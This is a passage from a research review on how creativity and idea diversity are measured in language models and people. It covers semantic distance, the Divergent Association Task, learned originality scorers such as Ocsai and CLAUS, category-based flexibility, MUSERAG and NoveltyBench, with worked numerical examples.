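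The deletions were reasonable, but researchers can only remove verbal habits they have noticed. A less obvious habit could raise or lower a model's score, and a difference of 0.04 is small enough for that to matter. A change in phrasing between two releases of a model could also look like a change in originality.

Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, compared 151 people with 151 sessions of GPT-4. They told each session to give as many answers as one particular person had given, so that neither group benefited from longer lists. GPT-4's answers averaged a semantic distance of 0.84 for a fork and 0.79 for a rope, against 0.79 and 0.68 for people's answers. People scored 0.11 higher on the fork than on the rope, the same as GPT-4's lead over them on the rope. GPT-4's answers were also more elaborate,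 and length can raise or lower the distance depending on how the tool combines the words.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, since developers have replaced these chatbots several times. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026) point out in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* that the classic creativity tests are older than the models and may have been in their training data. They suggest treating the measured advantage as an upper bound.

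Neither study provides much evidence about convergence, because both treated each session as a separate participant. In a pilot, Koivisto and Grassini saw the chatbots repeat some answers across sessions, so they ran no more than 11. A repeated answer gets the same semantic distance score each time. Hubert and colleagues' sessions had very similar average scores, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for each object, compared with 0.04 and 0.06 for people. But this doesn't show that the ideas were similar, because quite different ideas can be equally distant from "fork". Wenger and Kenett found that models match or outperform people on such tests, but that the models' answers resemble one another much more than people's do.

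### Distance from the prompt and distance among answers

Suppose a model answers the prompt "brick" five times and proposes carving the brick into a chess piece each time. If that idea has a semantic distance of 0.9 from the prompt (an invented figure), the average for the five answers is also 0.9, an excellent originality score. But the answers are identical, so all ten pairs have a distance of 0, and the pairwise distance of the set is 0.

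| Five answers to "brick" (invented numbers) | Average distance from the prompt | Pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|
| One remote idea, five times | 0.9 | 0 |
| Five different ordinary uses | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Five different remote ideas | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The first and third sets have the same originality score, although one contains a single idea and the other contains five. Average distance from the prompt ranks the repetitive set above the set of five ordinary uses, while pairwise distance ranks it last. Adding more runs or word spaces would not fix this, because average distance from the prompt does not compare the answers with each other.

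Distance from the prompt limits how far apart two answers can be. If two answers are each at an angle θ from the prompt, the angle between them is at most 2θ. A semantic distance of 0.1 means a cosine of 0.9 and an angle of 26°, so two such answers are at most 52° apart, a pairwise distance of at most 0.38. At a semantic distance of 0.9 the angle is 84°, and the pairwise distance can be anything from 0 to 1.98. Answers close to the prompt must therefore be fairly similar to one another, but remote answers may or may not be.

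Psychologists drew this distinction before they applied it to chatbots. The word lists in the fifth SemDis study came from a task that Johnson and colleagues had designed to measure "idea diversity", or how far a person's answers diverge from one another, which they likened to flexibility. In *Measuring flexibility*, Grajzel, Acar and colleagues also developed a text-mining score for flexibility. They say its measurement has lagged behind that of fluency and originality.

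### The Divergent Association Task

The Divergent Association Task (DAT), which Olson and colleagues published in 2021, measures only the distance among answers. It has no prompt object. People write ten nouns that are as unrelated to one another as possible, and the score comes from the first seven valid ones:

DAT = 100 × the average of 1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all pairs of words

The DAT score is the average distance between the 21 pairs that seven words make, multiplied by 100. The invented embeddings for brick answers A, B and C had an average pairwise distance of 0.21, which would be a very low score of 21. In Hubert and colleagues' study, people averaged 76.95 and GPT-4 averaged 84.56.

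In *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, Chen and Ding (2023) gave the task to five models. GPT-4's list, which began with giraffe, microscope, volcano and tambourine, scored 89.1, higher than 96% of the 8,572 people in the comparison. Scores from two alternatives to GloVe correlated with the GloVe scores at 0.82 and 0.91, so the scores didn't depend much on the word space. But nouns drawn at random from WordNet, an electronic dictionary, also outscored most people and most of the models. The task is hard for people because they keep thinking of related words, which doesn't affect a random draw. Rare words also tended to raise the score, and Chen and Ding note that these words have less stable vectors because they appear less often in the training texts.

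Haase, Hanel and Pokutta later revised the scoring in S-DAT, replacing the older word vectors with multilingual embeddings, and tested the result in eleven languages. Changing the embedding model requires recalibration because models differ in how widely they spread the same words. In a hypothetical case, GloVe gives two lists distances of 0.70 and 0.90, while a new model gives them 0.30 and 0.40. Doubling the new distances and adding 0.10 restores the old values, so researchers can compare new scores with old ones. The recalibrated score still describes the spread of words within one list.

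Repetition across runs can therefore go unnoticed on this task as well. Chen and Ding obtained GPT-4's DAT score of 89.1 with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so the model would in principle return the same list on every run. A hundred runs would then average 89.1 but contain only seven different scored words.

Pooling the words from all the runs would not reveal the problem either. The 700 words make 244,650 pairs, of which 34,650 pair a word with itself and have a distance of 0. The other 210,000 pairs still average 0.891, so the whole pool scores 76.5, almost exactly the average person's score for one list in Hubert and colleagues' study. Comparing the lists would reveal the problem, because any two of them share all seven words.

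## Language models as raters of originality

Semantic distance doesn't use human ratings, so its scores aren't fitted to them. Newer scorers are language models fine-tuned on answers that people have rated. Two of these, Ocsai and CLAUS, now often replace human raters in studies of the Alternate Uses Task.

### Training on human ratings

Ocsai (Open Creativity Scoring with Artificial Intelligence) began in 2023 as a modified version of OpenAI's GPT-3. According to Domanti and colleagues, its developers trained it on 27,217 rated answers from nine datasets. The training has four steps:

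1. The developers set some of the rated answers aside for testing.
2. They give the model an object and an answer, such as "brick" and "doorstop", and it predicts a score. Open Creativity Scoring's *Score with Ocsai* gives the range as 1 (very unoriginal) to 5.
3. A training algorithm compares the prediction with the human rating and adjusts the model slightly to reduce the error.
4. After thousands of such adjustments, the developers have the model score the answers they set aside.

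Domanti and colleagues cite correlations with human ratings of up to 0.81 for Ocsai and 0.20 for semantic distance. This means that Ocsai's scores account for up to 66% of the variance in the ratings and semantic distance for 4%. The 0.20 is near the low end of the range of about 0.12 to 0.40 that Patterson, Pronchick and colleagues (2025), in *CAP*, give for single answers. A newer version of SemDis reaches 0.52 in English.

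Patterson and colleagues built CLAUS (Cross-Lingual Alternate Uses Scoring) from XLM-RoBERTa, a model that handles many languages, using 136,621 rated answers. On answers that it had not seen in training, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.65 to 0.77 in ten languages. (Domanti and colleagues put the number of languages in the training data at 12.)

### New objects, languages and tasks

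Held-out answers make an easy test because they come from the same datasets as the training answers, with the same objects and raters. If one team of raters gave every joke a 4, a model can learn that rule and use it to score that team's held-out jokes correctly. A common answer such as "doorstop" may also appear word for word in both the training and test answers. Saretzki, Knopf and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models*, point out that correlations of 0.80 or more for single answers had come only from tests of this kind on English data.

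They ran a harder test with 49,391 German answers from eight studies by five research groups. Ocsai's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.66 and CLAUS's at 0.46. GPT-4, given only a short definition of creativity, reached 0.55. Errors in the human ratings explain only part of why these correlations fall short of 1. The ratings' reliability ranged from 0.79 to 0.90, so a perfect scorer could have reached about 0.89 (√0.79) even in the least reliable study.

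The results also depended on the object. Ocsai's correlation was 0.91 for a brick in one study and 0.43 for car tyres in another. Saretzki and colleagues suggest that a model's exposure to an object during training may matter, though the two studies also had different participants and raters. Patterson and colleagues don't let researchers who build tests on the CAP website add their own objects, partly to keep the scoring accurate.

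In *FAQ about Ocsai 1.5*, the developers report how a version of Ocsai trained only on English answers performed in ten other languages. The correlation was 0.63 in Spanish, 0.51 in Italian and 0.24 in Arabic. A multilingual version did better in every language except Spanish. But its training data included other answers from the test datasets, and the developers expect a smaller gain on new data. In September 2026, Huang and colleagues still described the use of automatic scorers across languages as largely untested.

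Developers usually train a new scorer for each new task. Patterson and colleagues offer separate scorers for short stories, design problems, drawings and scientific ideas. Their scores correlate with human ratings at 0.72 to 0.86 on answers like those in the training data. Training each scorer still requires people to rate thousands of answers first.

Saretzki and colleagues also compared the scorers with individual human raters by checking how closely each one's scores followed the total. On the original German answers, Ocsai was the best rater in two of five datasets and the worst in one. They conclude that a model might replace a single human rater, who is about equally unreliable, but not a panel. They also found that a model's scores could change over time and with the number of answers it scored at once. This is a serious drawback for tracking originality across releases, because a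 change in the scorer would look like a change in the models it scores.

### Answers from people and from GPT-4o

All of these tests used answers that people wrote. Patterson and colleagues warn that their scorers learned only from such answers and may be inaccurate for text from AI. Domanti and colleagues tested this with answers in Italian:

1. They asked 81 psychology students for original uses for a shoe and a fork, with three minutes for each. The students spoke their answers, and a researcher typed them out.
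2. They gave the same instructions to GPT-4o in 81 separate chats. GPT-4o produced 3,548 of the 4,813 answers, or 74%.
3. Two trained raters scored every answer from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written it.
4. Ocsai, CLAUS and GPT-4o scored the same answers. GPT-4o received the human raters' instructions.
5. The researchers divided the students at the median into a more creative and a less creative half. They repeated the division for each automatic scorer, using its own scores.

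They then had the three automatic scorers rate a shortened version of each answer that contained only its core idea. The average scores were:

| Scorer | Text scored | GPT-4o's answers | More creative half | Less creative half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Full answer | 1.99 | 2.11 | 1.96 |
| Ocsai | Full answer | 2.87 | 2.70 | 2.62 |
| Ocsai | Core idea | 2.77 | 2.80 | 2.46 |
| CLAUS | Full answer | 3.31 | 3.09 | 2.96 |
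| CLAUS | Core idea | 3.02 | 3.10 | 2.95 |
| GPT-4o | Full answer | 3.49 | 3.07 | 2.37 |
| GPT-4o | Core idea | 2.06 | 2.78 | 2.04 |

On full answers, all three automatic scorers put GPT-4o above the more creative half of the students, while the human raters put it below. Ocsai's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.59 for the students' answers but only 0.28 for all answers together. The automatic scorers agreed much better with one another, at 0.61 to 0.77, so they were responding to something that had less influence on the human raters.

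### When nearly every answer gets a 2

Ocsai's scoring doesn't fully explain the low correlation of 0.28. Because 94% of the human scores were 2.0, the correlation depends on how Ocsai scored the other 290 or so answers.

A simplified case shows how much this matters. Suppose the raters give 94% of the answers a 2 and the remaining 6% a 3. An automatic scorer spreads its scores along a bell curve and places exactly the right 6% at the top, so it makes no mistakes. The correlation between a score with two values and a continuous one is

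r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

Here p is the share of answers in the higher group, M₁ and M₀ are the automatic scorer's averages for the higher and lower groups, and s is the standard deviation of its scores. The top 6% of a bell curve averages 1.99 standard deviations above the mean, and the other 94% averages 0.13 below it. The gap is 2.11 when computed from the unrounded averages, so even a flawless scorer would reach only r = 2.11 × √(0.06 × 0.94) = 0.50.

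The real ratings had more than two values, so their exact ceiling is different, but the example shows that 0.28 is less poor than it looks. Some of the difference between 0.59 and 0.28 may also arise because the ratings varied less for GPT-4o's answers (a standard deviation of 0.23) than for those of the more creative students (0.38), which left less variation for Ocsai to match.

The bunching also weakens the evidence from the human raters. They scored the more creative students only 0.12 points above GPT-4o on a five-point scale. The difference is clearest at the top, where they gave scores between 4 and 5 to 13 of the students' 1,265 answers (1.0%) and 6 of GPT-4o's 3,548 (0.2%), but those are very few answers on which to rank people and a model.

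### Scoring only the core idea

Domanti and colleagues suspected that the automatic scorers were giving higher scores to more detailed answers. GPT-4o tends to explain its ideas, whereas students, who had three minutes to speak their answers, often named a use and moved on. Domanti and colleagues therefore shortened the AI-written answers before scoring them, as Arora, Thabane and colleagues had done in 2025. One answer, which suggested filling a shoe with sand and pebbles and making a tiny rake from toothpicks, became "Portable Zen Garden". They also tidied the students' answers, for instance by changing "as small bag" to "small bag".

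Shortening GPT-4o's answers lowered its average rating of them by 1.43 points, from 3.49 to 2.06. If the shortened answers kept the same ideas, this drop directly measures how much GPT-4o's ratings had depended on detail. CLAUS's average for the same answers fell by 0.29, and Ocsai's by 0.10.

After answers were cut to their core ideas, all three scorers gave the more creative students higher scores than GPT-4o. With Ocsai, the difference was only 0.04 points (p = 0.051), and GPT-4o's estimated lead over the less creative students did not shrink. It was 0.25 on full answers and 0.30 on core ideas.

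The study leaves two problems open. First, the human raters never scored the core ideas, and their ratings of GPT-4o might have fallen too if they had. Raters in the first SemDis study also tended to prefer longer answers, and Domanti and colleagues say that future research should test whether detail sways people. Second, detail is sometimes part of the idea. One student proposed using a fork as a bridge for ants to cross from one side of an anthill to the other. Shortening this to "bridge" would remove what makes it original. Whoever shortens an answer must first decide where the idea ends, which is the same judgment that led MUSERAG's two assistants to such different numbers of groups.

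### Length or authorship

Domanti and colleagues call the scorers' preference for GPT-4o's answers a self-preference bias, meaning that a model favours text like its own. This explanation fits GPT-4o and perhaps Ocsai, since both studies used version 1.6, which Saretzki and colleagues describe as built on GPT-4o mini. It fits CLAUS less well, because CLAUS belongs to a different model family and still gave GPT-4o the highest average. Sensitivity to detail would explain why all three scorers preferred GPT-4o's answers, without any recognition of authorship.

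Domanti and colleagues describe two earlier studies that give conflicting evidence about whether length explains the higher scores Ocsai gives to answers written by or with language models. Min Tang and colleagues (2025) compared answers from pairs of people with answers from people working with ChatGPT. Ocsai rated the ChatGPT group's answers as more original than human raters did, but the group's advantage shrank significantly when the researchers controlled for the number of characters in each answer. Arora and colleagues used Ocsai to score shortened answers from ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0, and all three models still scored higher than the students.

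The results of Arora and colleagues and Domanti and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because Arora and colleagues compared the models with all their students, whereas Domanti and colleagues highlighted the more creative half. In the Italian data, Ocsai's average score for core ideas was 2.77 for GPT-4o, and 2.80 and 2.46 for the two halves of the students. If the two halves gave similar numbers of answers, the students averaged about 2.63 overall, so Ocsai rated GPT-4o's core ideas above the average student's in both studies. By the same calculation, CLAUS rated GPT-4o and the students about equally (3.02 against 3.03), while GPT-4o rated its own core ideas below the students' (2.06 against 2.41). Whether the model or the students are rated more original therefore depends on the scorer and on which students the model is compared with.

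*Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?* (Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues, 2024) used answers that were short from the start. Four models wrote 300 uses for five objects, with instructions to keep each use to five words and avoid adjectives. The same models then scored and ranked all the uses, and their judgments correlated with one another at above 0.7 on average. They did not favour their own uses, as one would expect if detail caused most of the preference in the Italian study. But every answer came from a model, so the experiment can't show whether models favour AI text over human text. The researchers also had no human ratings. They checked the scores against the prompts that had produced the uses, assuming that a request for highly creative uses yields more creative ones.

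### Repetition across runs

Reducing answers to their core ideas makes a scorer less sensitive to wording, but the scorer still rates each answer separately, so it misses repetition across answers, as human ratings and semantic distance do. Ocsai learned from ratings that reflect what was uncommon among the people in its training datasets. If all 81 GPT-4o chats had proposed a portable Zen garden, each would therefore get about the same score as a student who suggested it once.

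Domanti and colleagues analysed Ocsai's ratings and estimated zero variance between participants, with chats and students taken together. Once they accounted for the group and the object, knowing which student or chat had given an answer did not help to predict its score. They interpret this as a sign of homogenisation, but similar average ratings are no better evidence of shared ideas than similar average semantic distances were. A language model judge can test for repetition directly by deciding whether two answers share an idea.

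## Counting ideas by category, by hand and by model

Of the four usual scores on the Alternate Uses Task, flexibility comes closest to measuring the diversity of ideas. Unlike fluency or originality ratings, it depends on how the answers relate to one another, so ten answers that all use the object as a doorstop score low, however cleverly they are phrased.

### Categories and switches

The two versions of flexibility, the number of categories and the number of switches between them, can give quite different results for the same answers. Suppose someone lists seven uses for a brick: wall, path, oven, doorstop, paperweight, hammer, nutcracker. Sorted into "building", "weight" and "tool", these uses make three categories and two switches. In the order wall, doorstop, hammer, path, paperweight, nutcracker, oven, they still make three categories but have six switches. The number of categories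 measures the range of ideas a person found, while the number of switches reflects how they searched. Separate runs of a model have no order, so only the category count makes sense for them.

Both counts grow with the length of the list. Some researchers therefore divide the number of categories by the number of answers, which gives 3/7 = 0.43 here. *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models* (2025) leaves out fluency because models return exactly as many answers as a researcher requests. For flexibility, it uses Ocsai to score every pair of a participant's answers. But Ocsai was trained to rate the originality of a use for an object, so its score for a pair of uses is hard to interpret.

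Someone also has to choose the categories, and broad ones can make varied answers look alike. In *PAUSE* (2026), a self-reflection tool for people who hand mental work over to AI, five different ways to throw or break a brick all count as "weapon", so a person who gives only those five answers gets the worst score. That score is fair only if smashing a lock and throwing a brick at a burglar are the same idea.

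Teams often settle such questions by discussion, so they have no measure of agreement. For the dataset behind MUSERAG, two assistants sorted the answers independently, and Bangash and colleagues compared the two groupings with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for the overlap expected by chance and 1 for identical groupings. The average was 0.66. The researchers also used each assistant's groups to compute originality scores for the 109 participants, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.72 to 0.79, depending on the scoring rule. The assistants therefore ranked people in a similar order, even though one made 1.7 times as many groups as the other.

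### Tracing switches automatically

Nath, Dayan and Stevenson (2024), in *Characterising the Creative Process in Humans and Large Language Models*, automated the count of switches:

1. They collected uses for a brick and a paperclip from 220 students, who had ten minutes per object, and from eight models. Each model answered five times at each of 11 temperatures between 0 and 1.
2. They converted every answer to an embedding and had a clustering program merge similar answers into categories. They stopped the merging when the least similar pair in a category still had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 on average. The 2,770 different uses for a brick ended up in 26 categories.
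3. They recorded a jump when an answer was in a different category from the previous one and its similarity to that answer was also below a threshold. The second condition prevents a jump between two close ideas, such as "piercing" and "ring", that happen to lie on either side of a category boundary.
4. They set that threshold so that the program caught at least 80% of the jumps that Nath had marked by hand in the brick answers, and at least 80% of the non-jumps.

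As earlier research on people would predict, students jumped more often when listing uses than when naming animals, and they took longer over answers that began a new category. Among 81 students with long enough lists, the number of jumps for the brick correlated at 0.42 with the number for the paperclip, which is typical for this kind of test. For models the correlation was only 0.22. Llama and Gemini mostly stayed within a few categories for the brick but jumped often for the paperclip, so a test with one object is a poor measure of how flexible a model is. Temperature had no effect on the number of jumps for either object.

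On average, models jumped about as often as people. But the number of jumps, like any score for a single list, doesn't measure whether ideas repeat across runs. The categories and the similarities also came from the same embedding model, so an error in one is likely to appear in the other. Each answer had only one category, although "throw a brick to produce sound" is about both throwing and noise.

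### Having a model name the categories

Clustering produces groups without names. In *Assessing Creativity Across Multi-Step Intervention Using Generative AI Models*, Hadas and Hershkovitz (2025) describe their 2024 method, in which ChatGPT also names the categories. The model reads all the answers for an object and proposes categories, such as "Animal-related Uses" and "Art and Craft Supplies" for a shoe. It then assigns each answer to one of them, so "mouse trap" goes under animals. A person's flexibility is the number of categories their answers fall into.

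These scores correlated with human ones at about 0.9 when the number of categories was close to the square root of the number of answers, such as 10 categories for 100 answers. Earlier methods based on semantic distance correlated with human scores at less than 0.25.

In *Validating AI-Based Scoring of Divergent Thinking in Elementary School Children*, Hadas, Avital-Lev and Hershkovitz (2025) later applied the method to 575 uses for a chair suggested by 106 children aged about eight to ten. Three researchers agreed on 19 categories, while GPT-4o, asked to produce 15 to 20, proposed 20. About 78% of the answers fell into human categories that had a direct counterpart in the model's list. The model's flexibility scores for the children again correlated at 0.90 with the human scores, and repeated runs gave almost identical results.

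The 0.90 correlation probably overstates how well the model sorts answers into categories. The children gave 5.4 answers on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5. A program that assigned answers to 20 categories at random would give a child with one answer a flexibility of 1, a child with five answers about 4.5, and a child with ten about 8.0. Its scores would correlate with the human ones because both increase with the length of the list. A test on lists of equal length would separate sorting accuracy from the effect of list length.

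To compare models with this method, a researcher has to pool all the models' answers, have the categories named once, and then count how many each model uses. If the researcher instead requests 15 to 20 categories for each model's answers separately, every model will have 15 to 20, however many different ideas it proposed. Deng and colleagues avoided this problem by applying one fixed taxonomy to both people and models.

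### Sorting answers into idea groups

Flexibility categories are broad, and a doorstop and a paperweight usually share one. MUSERAG, also called MuseScorer, aims for the narrower groups that rarity scoring needs, in which only rephrasings of one idea belong together. It handles one answer at a time:

1. The program searches the existing groups for the ten whose descriptions are closest to the new answer in embedding space.
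2. A language model reads the answer and the ten descriptions and decides whether the answer rephrases any of them.
3. If it does, the answer joins that group. If not, it starts a new group, and its text becomes the group's description.

An earlier prototype showed the model every group each time, but the prompts became too long after about 150 groups. The search step solves this by showing only ten groups, though the right one may not be among them. Showing 5 or 15 groups gave similar results, as did shuffling the order of the answers.

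The best version, which used the open model Llama 3.3, reached an adjusted mutual information of 0.59 with the first assistant's groups, compared with 0.66 between the two assistants. The program's originality scores for the 109 participants correlated with the first assistant's at 0.89, while the second assistant's correlated with the first's at 0.77 under the same scoring rule.

Ordinary clustering did much worse, with the best of four methods reaching only 0.39. These methods split the answers too finely, into 588 to 838 groups per task, where the assistants had made about 231 and 400. Clustering scored as high as MUSERAG, about 0.86, on a more lenient statistic that doesn't correct for chance. But very small groups inflate that statistic, so it is a poor test of whether a program has found the right ideas.

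Bangash and colleagues compared four rarity scores. One gives each answer 1/m points, where m is the number of people who had the idea. If five people suggest a doorstop, each earns 0.2 and together they earn 1. As long as nobody gives the same idea twice, the points in a sample add up to the number of different ideas in it. But the researchers prefer a score with cut-offs at 1%, 3% and 10% of people, because it did best in their checks.

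MUSERAG groups ideas across the whole sample, so it can detect convergence if each run of a model counts as a participant. An idea that 60 of 100 runs propose then forms one group of 60.

### The effective number of ideas

Counting groups gives an idea from one run the same weight as an idea from eighty. The effective number of ideas takes the difference into account:

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the answers that express idea i, and the sum in the exponent is the entropy of the shares. Suppose that 80 of 100 runs propose a doorstop, 10 a paperweight and 10 a garden path:

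−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.230 = 0.639

exp(0.639) = 1.9

The answers contain three ideas, but the effective number of ideas is only about 1.9, meaning the answers are about as varied as 1.9 equally common ideas. The effective number would be 3 if each idea had a third of the answers, and 1 if every run proposed a doorstop.

The same formula can measure how similar two models' ideas are. Suppose a second model has the same shares, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If its three ideas are also the same, with matching shares, pooling the two models' answers leaves the effective number at 1.9. If all three of its ideas are different, the effective number of the pool is 3.8, twice that of either model. For two equally varied models with equal numbers of answers, the ratio of the pooled effective number to that of one model therefore ranges from 1 (the same ideas in the same proportions)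 to 2 (no ideas in common).

### Grouping by what a user would gain

NoveltyBench treats two outputs as equivalent if a user who had seen one would gain nothing from the other, which is a looser standard than requiring one to rephrase the other. To automate this judgment, Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs themselves and trained a small language model on 1,000 of them. For each prompt, a program sorts ten outputs into groups, one at a time. It compares each output with a randomly chosen member of every existing group, puts it in the first group that matches, and starts a new group if none does. The number of groups is the tested model's score.

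The benchmark has 1,100 prompts. The researchers wrote 100, asking for random choices, facts with many right answers, creative writing, and opinions. The other 1,000 came from real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers sampled 20 models at a temperature of 1. Within Google's Gemma 2 family, the average number of different answers fell from 5.66 for the smallest model to 3.25 and 3.03 for the larger ones. The pattern was less clear among the Llama models, where the largest scored 3.20 and a 70-billion-parameter model from a later release scored 2.49. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

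A model can also produce variety by writing badly, so Zhang and colleagues added a score that counts quality:

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × newᵢ × uᵢ

In this formula, k is the number of outputs, uᵢ is another model's rating of the i-th output's quality from 1 to 10, and newᵢ is 1 if the output starts a new group and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that a user asks for one more answer is p, which the researchers set at 0.8. With ten outputs, a model that gives the same perfect answer every time has a utility of 2.24, and a model that gives ten different perfect answers has a utility of 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's utility was 2.36, close to that of a model that repeats one perfect answer. Llama-3.2-1B had the most varied outputs but a utility of only 2.81, so many of its answers must have been poor. The smallest Gemma 2 model had the highest utility, 4.63.

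Not every user wants variety. Zhang and colleagues asked for the best car to buy in 2023. All five of the GPT-4o answers they print recommend the same Toyota, while eight people named eight different cars. They point out that one person would probably also give the same answer each time. The repetition matters more if many people ask the same model.

### Repeated plots

Stories are harder to sort than uses for a brick because one story contains many ideas. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 for 100 continuations of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a lost man asks a policeman for directions. Kafka's policeman tells the man to give it up and turns away. In 50 of GPT-4's versions, the policeman sends him to the second street on the left, and in 18 to the second on the right. A bakery appears as a landmark in 16.

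If these directions count as ideas, the effective number of ideas in the 100 continuations is at most 8.4, assuming the other 32 continuations all differ from one another. If those 32 all do the same thing, the effective number is 2.8.

Xu and colleagues turned this observation into a score they call Sui Generis (Latin for "of its own kind"):

1. They cut a story into short segments, of 50 words for stories from an online forum and 30 words for summaries of television episodes.
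2. They gave a model the story up to each point and had it write 20 continuations from there.
3. GPT-4 judged whether each continuation contained a plot development similar to a given later segment, ignoring details such as names and dates.
4. They combined the results into a score for each segment:

SGᵢ = −Σ λʲ ln pᵢⱼ / Σ λʲ

Here pᵢⱼ is the share of continuations that repeat segment i when the model has seen only the first j segments, and j runs from 1 to i − 1. The weight λ is 0.9, so a repeat counts for more when the model has seen less of the story. Rarer plot developments score higher. If a story's third segment appears in 2 of 20 continuations after one segment and in 10 of 20 after two, its score is (0.9 × 2.30 + 0.81 × 0.69)/(0.9 + 0.81) = 1.5.

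The test covered 100 human stories and the versions that GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 wrote from the same openings, about 3,700 segments in all. Human segments scored far higher than those of either model. LLaMA-3's plot ideas were also almost as common in GPT-4's output as in its own. When GPT-4 wrote the continuations used to score LLaMA-3's stories, the scores rose by only 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the forum stories, compared with a gap of more than 6 points between LLaMA-3 and people.

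The comparison with people is uneven because the researchers compared every story, whether by a model or a person, with other stories by models. A high score for a human story means that models seldom write what that person wrote, but other people might. A plot that is a cliché among amateur writers could still score high. Comparing human stories with 20 continuations by other people would show whether people repeat each other's ideas. The finding that models repeat themselves and each other doesn't depend on the human scores.

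Scoring a ten-segment story takes 910 calls to a language model, about $7 at the prices of GPT-4.1 when the paper appeared.

### Splitting long texts into claims

An essay can contain an unusual claim among ordinary ones, and an embedding of the whole text would not separate them. In *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) use GPT-4.1-mini to extract each essay's claims, reasons, evidence, counterarguments and rebuttals, then embed each one separately. They score a claim's rarity as one minus its average cosine similarity to the five nearest claims in the collection. An essay's claim rarity is the average over its claims.

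They applied this to 1,375 essays by school students and 1,000 by language models, on car-free cities and on the American Electoral College. Claim rarity averaged 0.170 for the students and 0.037 for the models, so a typical claim by a model had a similarity of about 0.96 to its five nearest neighbours. The models' evidence was also more common, with a rarity of 0.048 against 0.092 for the students. The models resembled the students in the form of their arguments, such as the number of reasons per claim and whether they answered objections. The overall originality score, which combines all of these measures with a quality rating, did not differ significantly between the two groups. The models' much higher quality ratings offset their common claims, so the combined score alone does not show the convergence.

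Peter and colleagues reduced long texts further, to keywords that a language model extracted from answers about solutions to climate change. They clustered 12,000 of the 95,568 different keywords, corrected the clusters by hand and named them, and a program assigned the rest to the nearest topic. This gave 48 topics, with 89% accuracy in a manual check. Named topics have an advantage over rarity scores because they show which ideas are missing as well as how narrow the output is.

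### How finely to cut

These methods divide answers at very different levels of detail:

| Who or what sorted the answers | Answers | Groups | Answers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nath and colleagues, clustering (brick) | 2,770 | 26 | 107 |
| Hadas and colleagues, three raters (chair) | 575 | 19 | 30 |
| Hadas and colleagues, GPT-4o (chair) | 575 | 20 | 29 |
| Bangash and colleagues, second assistant | about 1,140 | 231 | 4.9 |
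| Bangash and colleagues, first assistant | about 1,140 | 400 | 2.9 |
| Bangash and colleagues, MUSERAG | about 1,140 | 255 to 465 | 2.5 to 4.5 |
| Bangash and colleagues, ordinary clustering | about 1,140 | 588 to 838 | 1.4 to 1.9 |

Nath and colleagues removed duplicates before they clustered the answers, so their groups would be even larger on the same basis as the others.

The level of detail in the categories can change which of two models looks more diverse. Suppose two models are each asked 100 times for a use for a brick. Model X proposes a doorstop, a paperweight, a bookend and a boat anchor in 25 runs each, and model Y proposes a doorstop in 50 runs and a garden wall in 50. With narrow categories, X has an effective number of 4 and Y has 2. With broad categories, all four of X's ideas are weights, so X has 1 and Y still has 2. Both results are valid, because X offers more choice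 to someone who already wants a weight, and Y offers more to someone who doesn't know what to do with a brick. Researchers can check for this by sorting the answers at two or more levels of detail and reporting whether the ranking holds.

The judge's instructions also set the level of detail at which it counts ideas. Xu and colleagues note that a different prompt would make GPT-4 count smaller repetitions, such as the turn to the left in the Kafka continuations, instead of larger plot developments. Embeddings give less control over what counts as the same idea, because the only setting is a similarity threshold.

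### How many answers

Collecting more answers reveals more ideas. If an idea has a 1% chance of appearing in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10% in 10 runs and 63% in 100. In the dataset that Bangash and colleagues used, a few groups were very large and many had only one or two members, so there were probably other rare ideas that nobody in the sample mentioned. Group counts are therefore comparable only between models with the same number of runs. Rare ideas affect the effective number less, but small samples still understate it, since ten answers can't contain more than ten ideas.

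Xu and colleagues found that a small sample can hide a difference. They had GPT-4 write a story piece by piece, choosing the most unusual of 100 candidates at each step. When compared with 20 continuations, the story scored as high as a human one. When compared with 100 continuations, it scored 3.8, which was 6.4 points below the human story.

The formula helps to explain this. The highest segment score that Xu and colleagues report is 13.82, which equals −ln(0.000001), so they seem to have replaced a share of zero with one in a million. A segment that appears in one of 20 continuations every time scores only 3.0. A story's average therefore depends heavily on how many of its segments had no match, and each extra continuation is another chance to find a match.

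Rankings are also unstable in small collections. Inoshita and colleagues drew random samples of essays and recalculated how unusual each essay's argument structure was. With 30 to 50 essays, the ranking correlated at only about 0.5 with the ranking from the full collection. The correlation reached 0.8 with about 300 essays and 0.9 with 700. Like other rarity scores, claim rarity tends to fall as the collection grows, because a claim's five nearest neighbours get closer.

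### When the judge confuses wording with ideas

A language model judge should ignore wording, but none does so perfectly. Xu and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4, on 20 pairs of plot segments that four people had also judged. Its judgments correlated with the average human judgment at 0.85, compared with 0.50 for embeddings and 0.33 for a measure of shared word sequences. The sample was small, and the four people agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.33). When the researchers had LLaMA-3 paraphrase ten human-written stories, the Sui Generis scores fell by 4% on average, while a measure of how predictable the words are fell by 15%.

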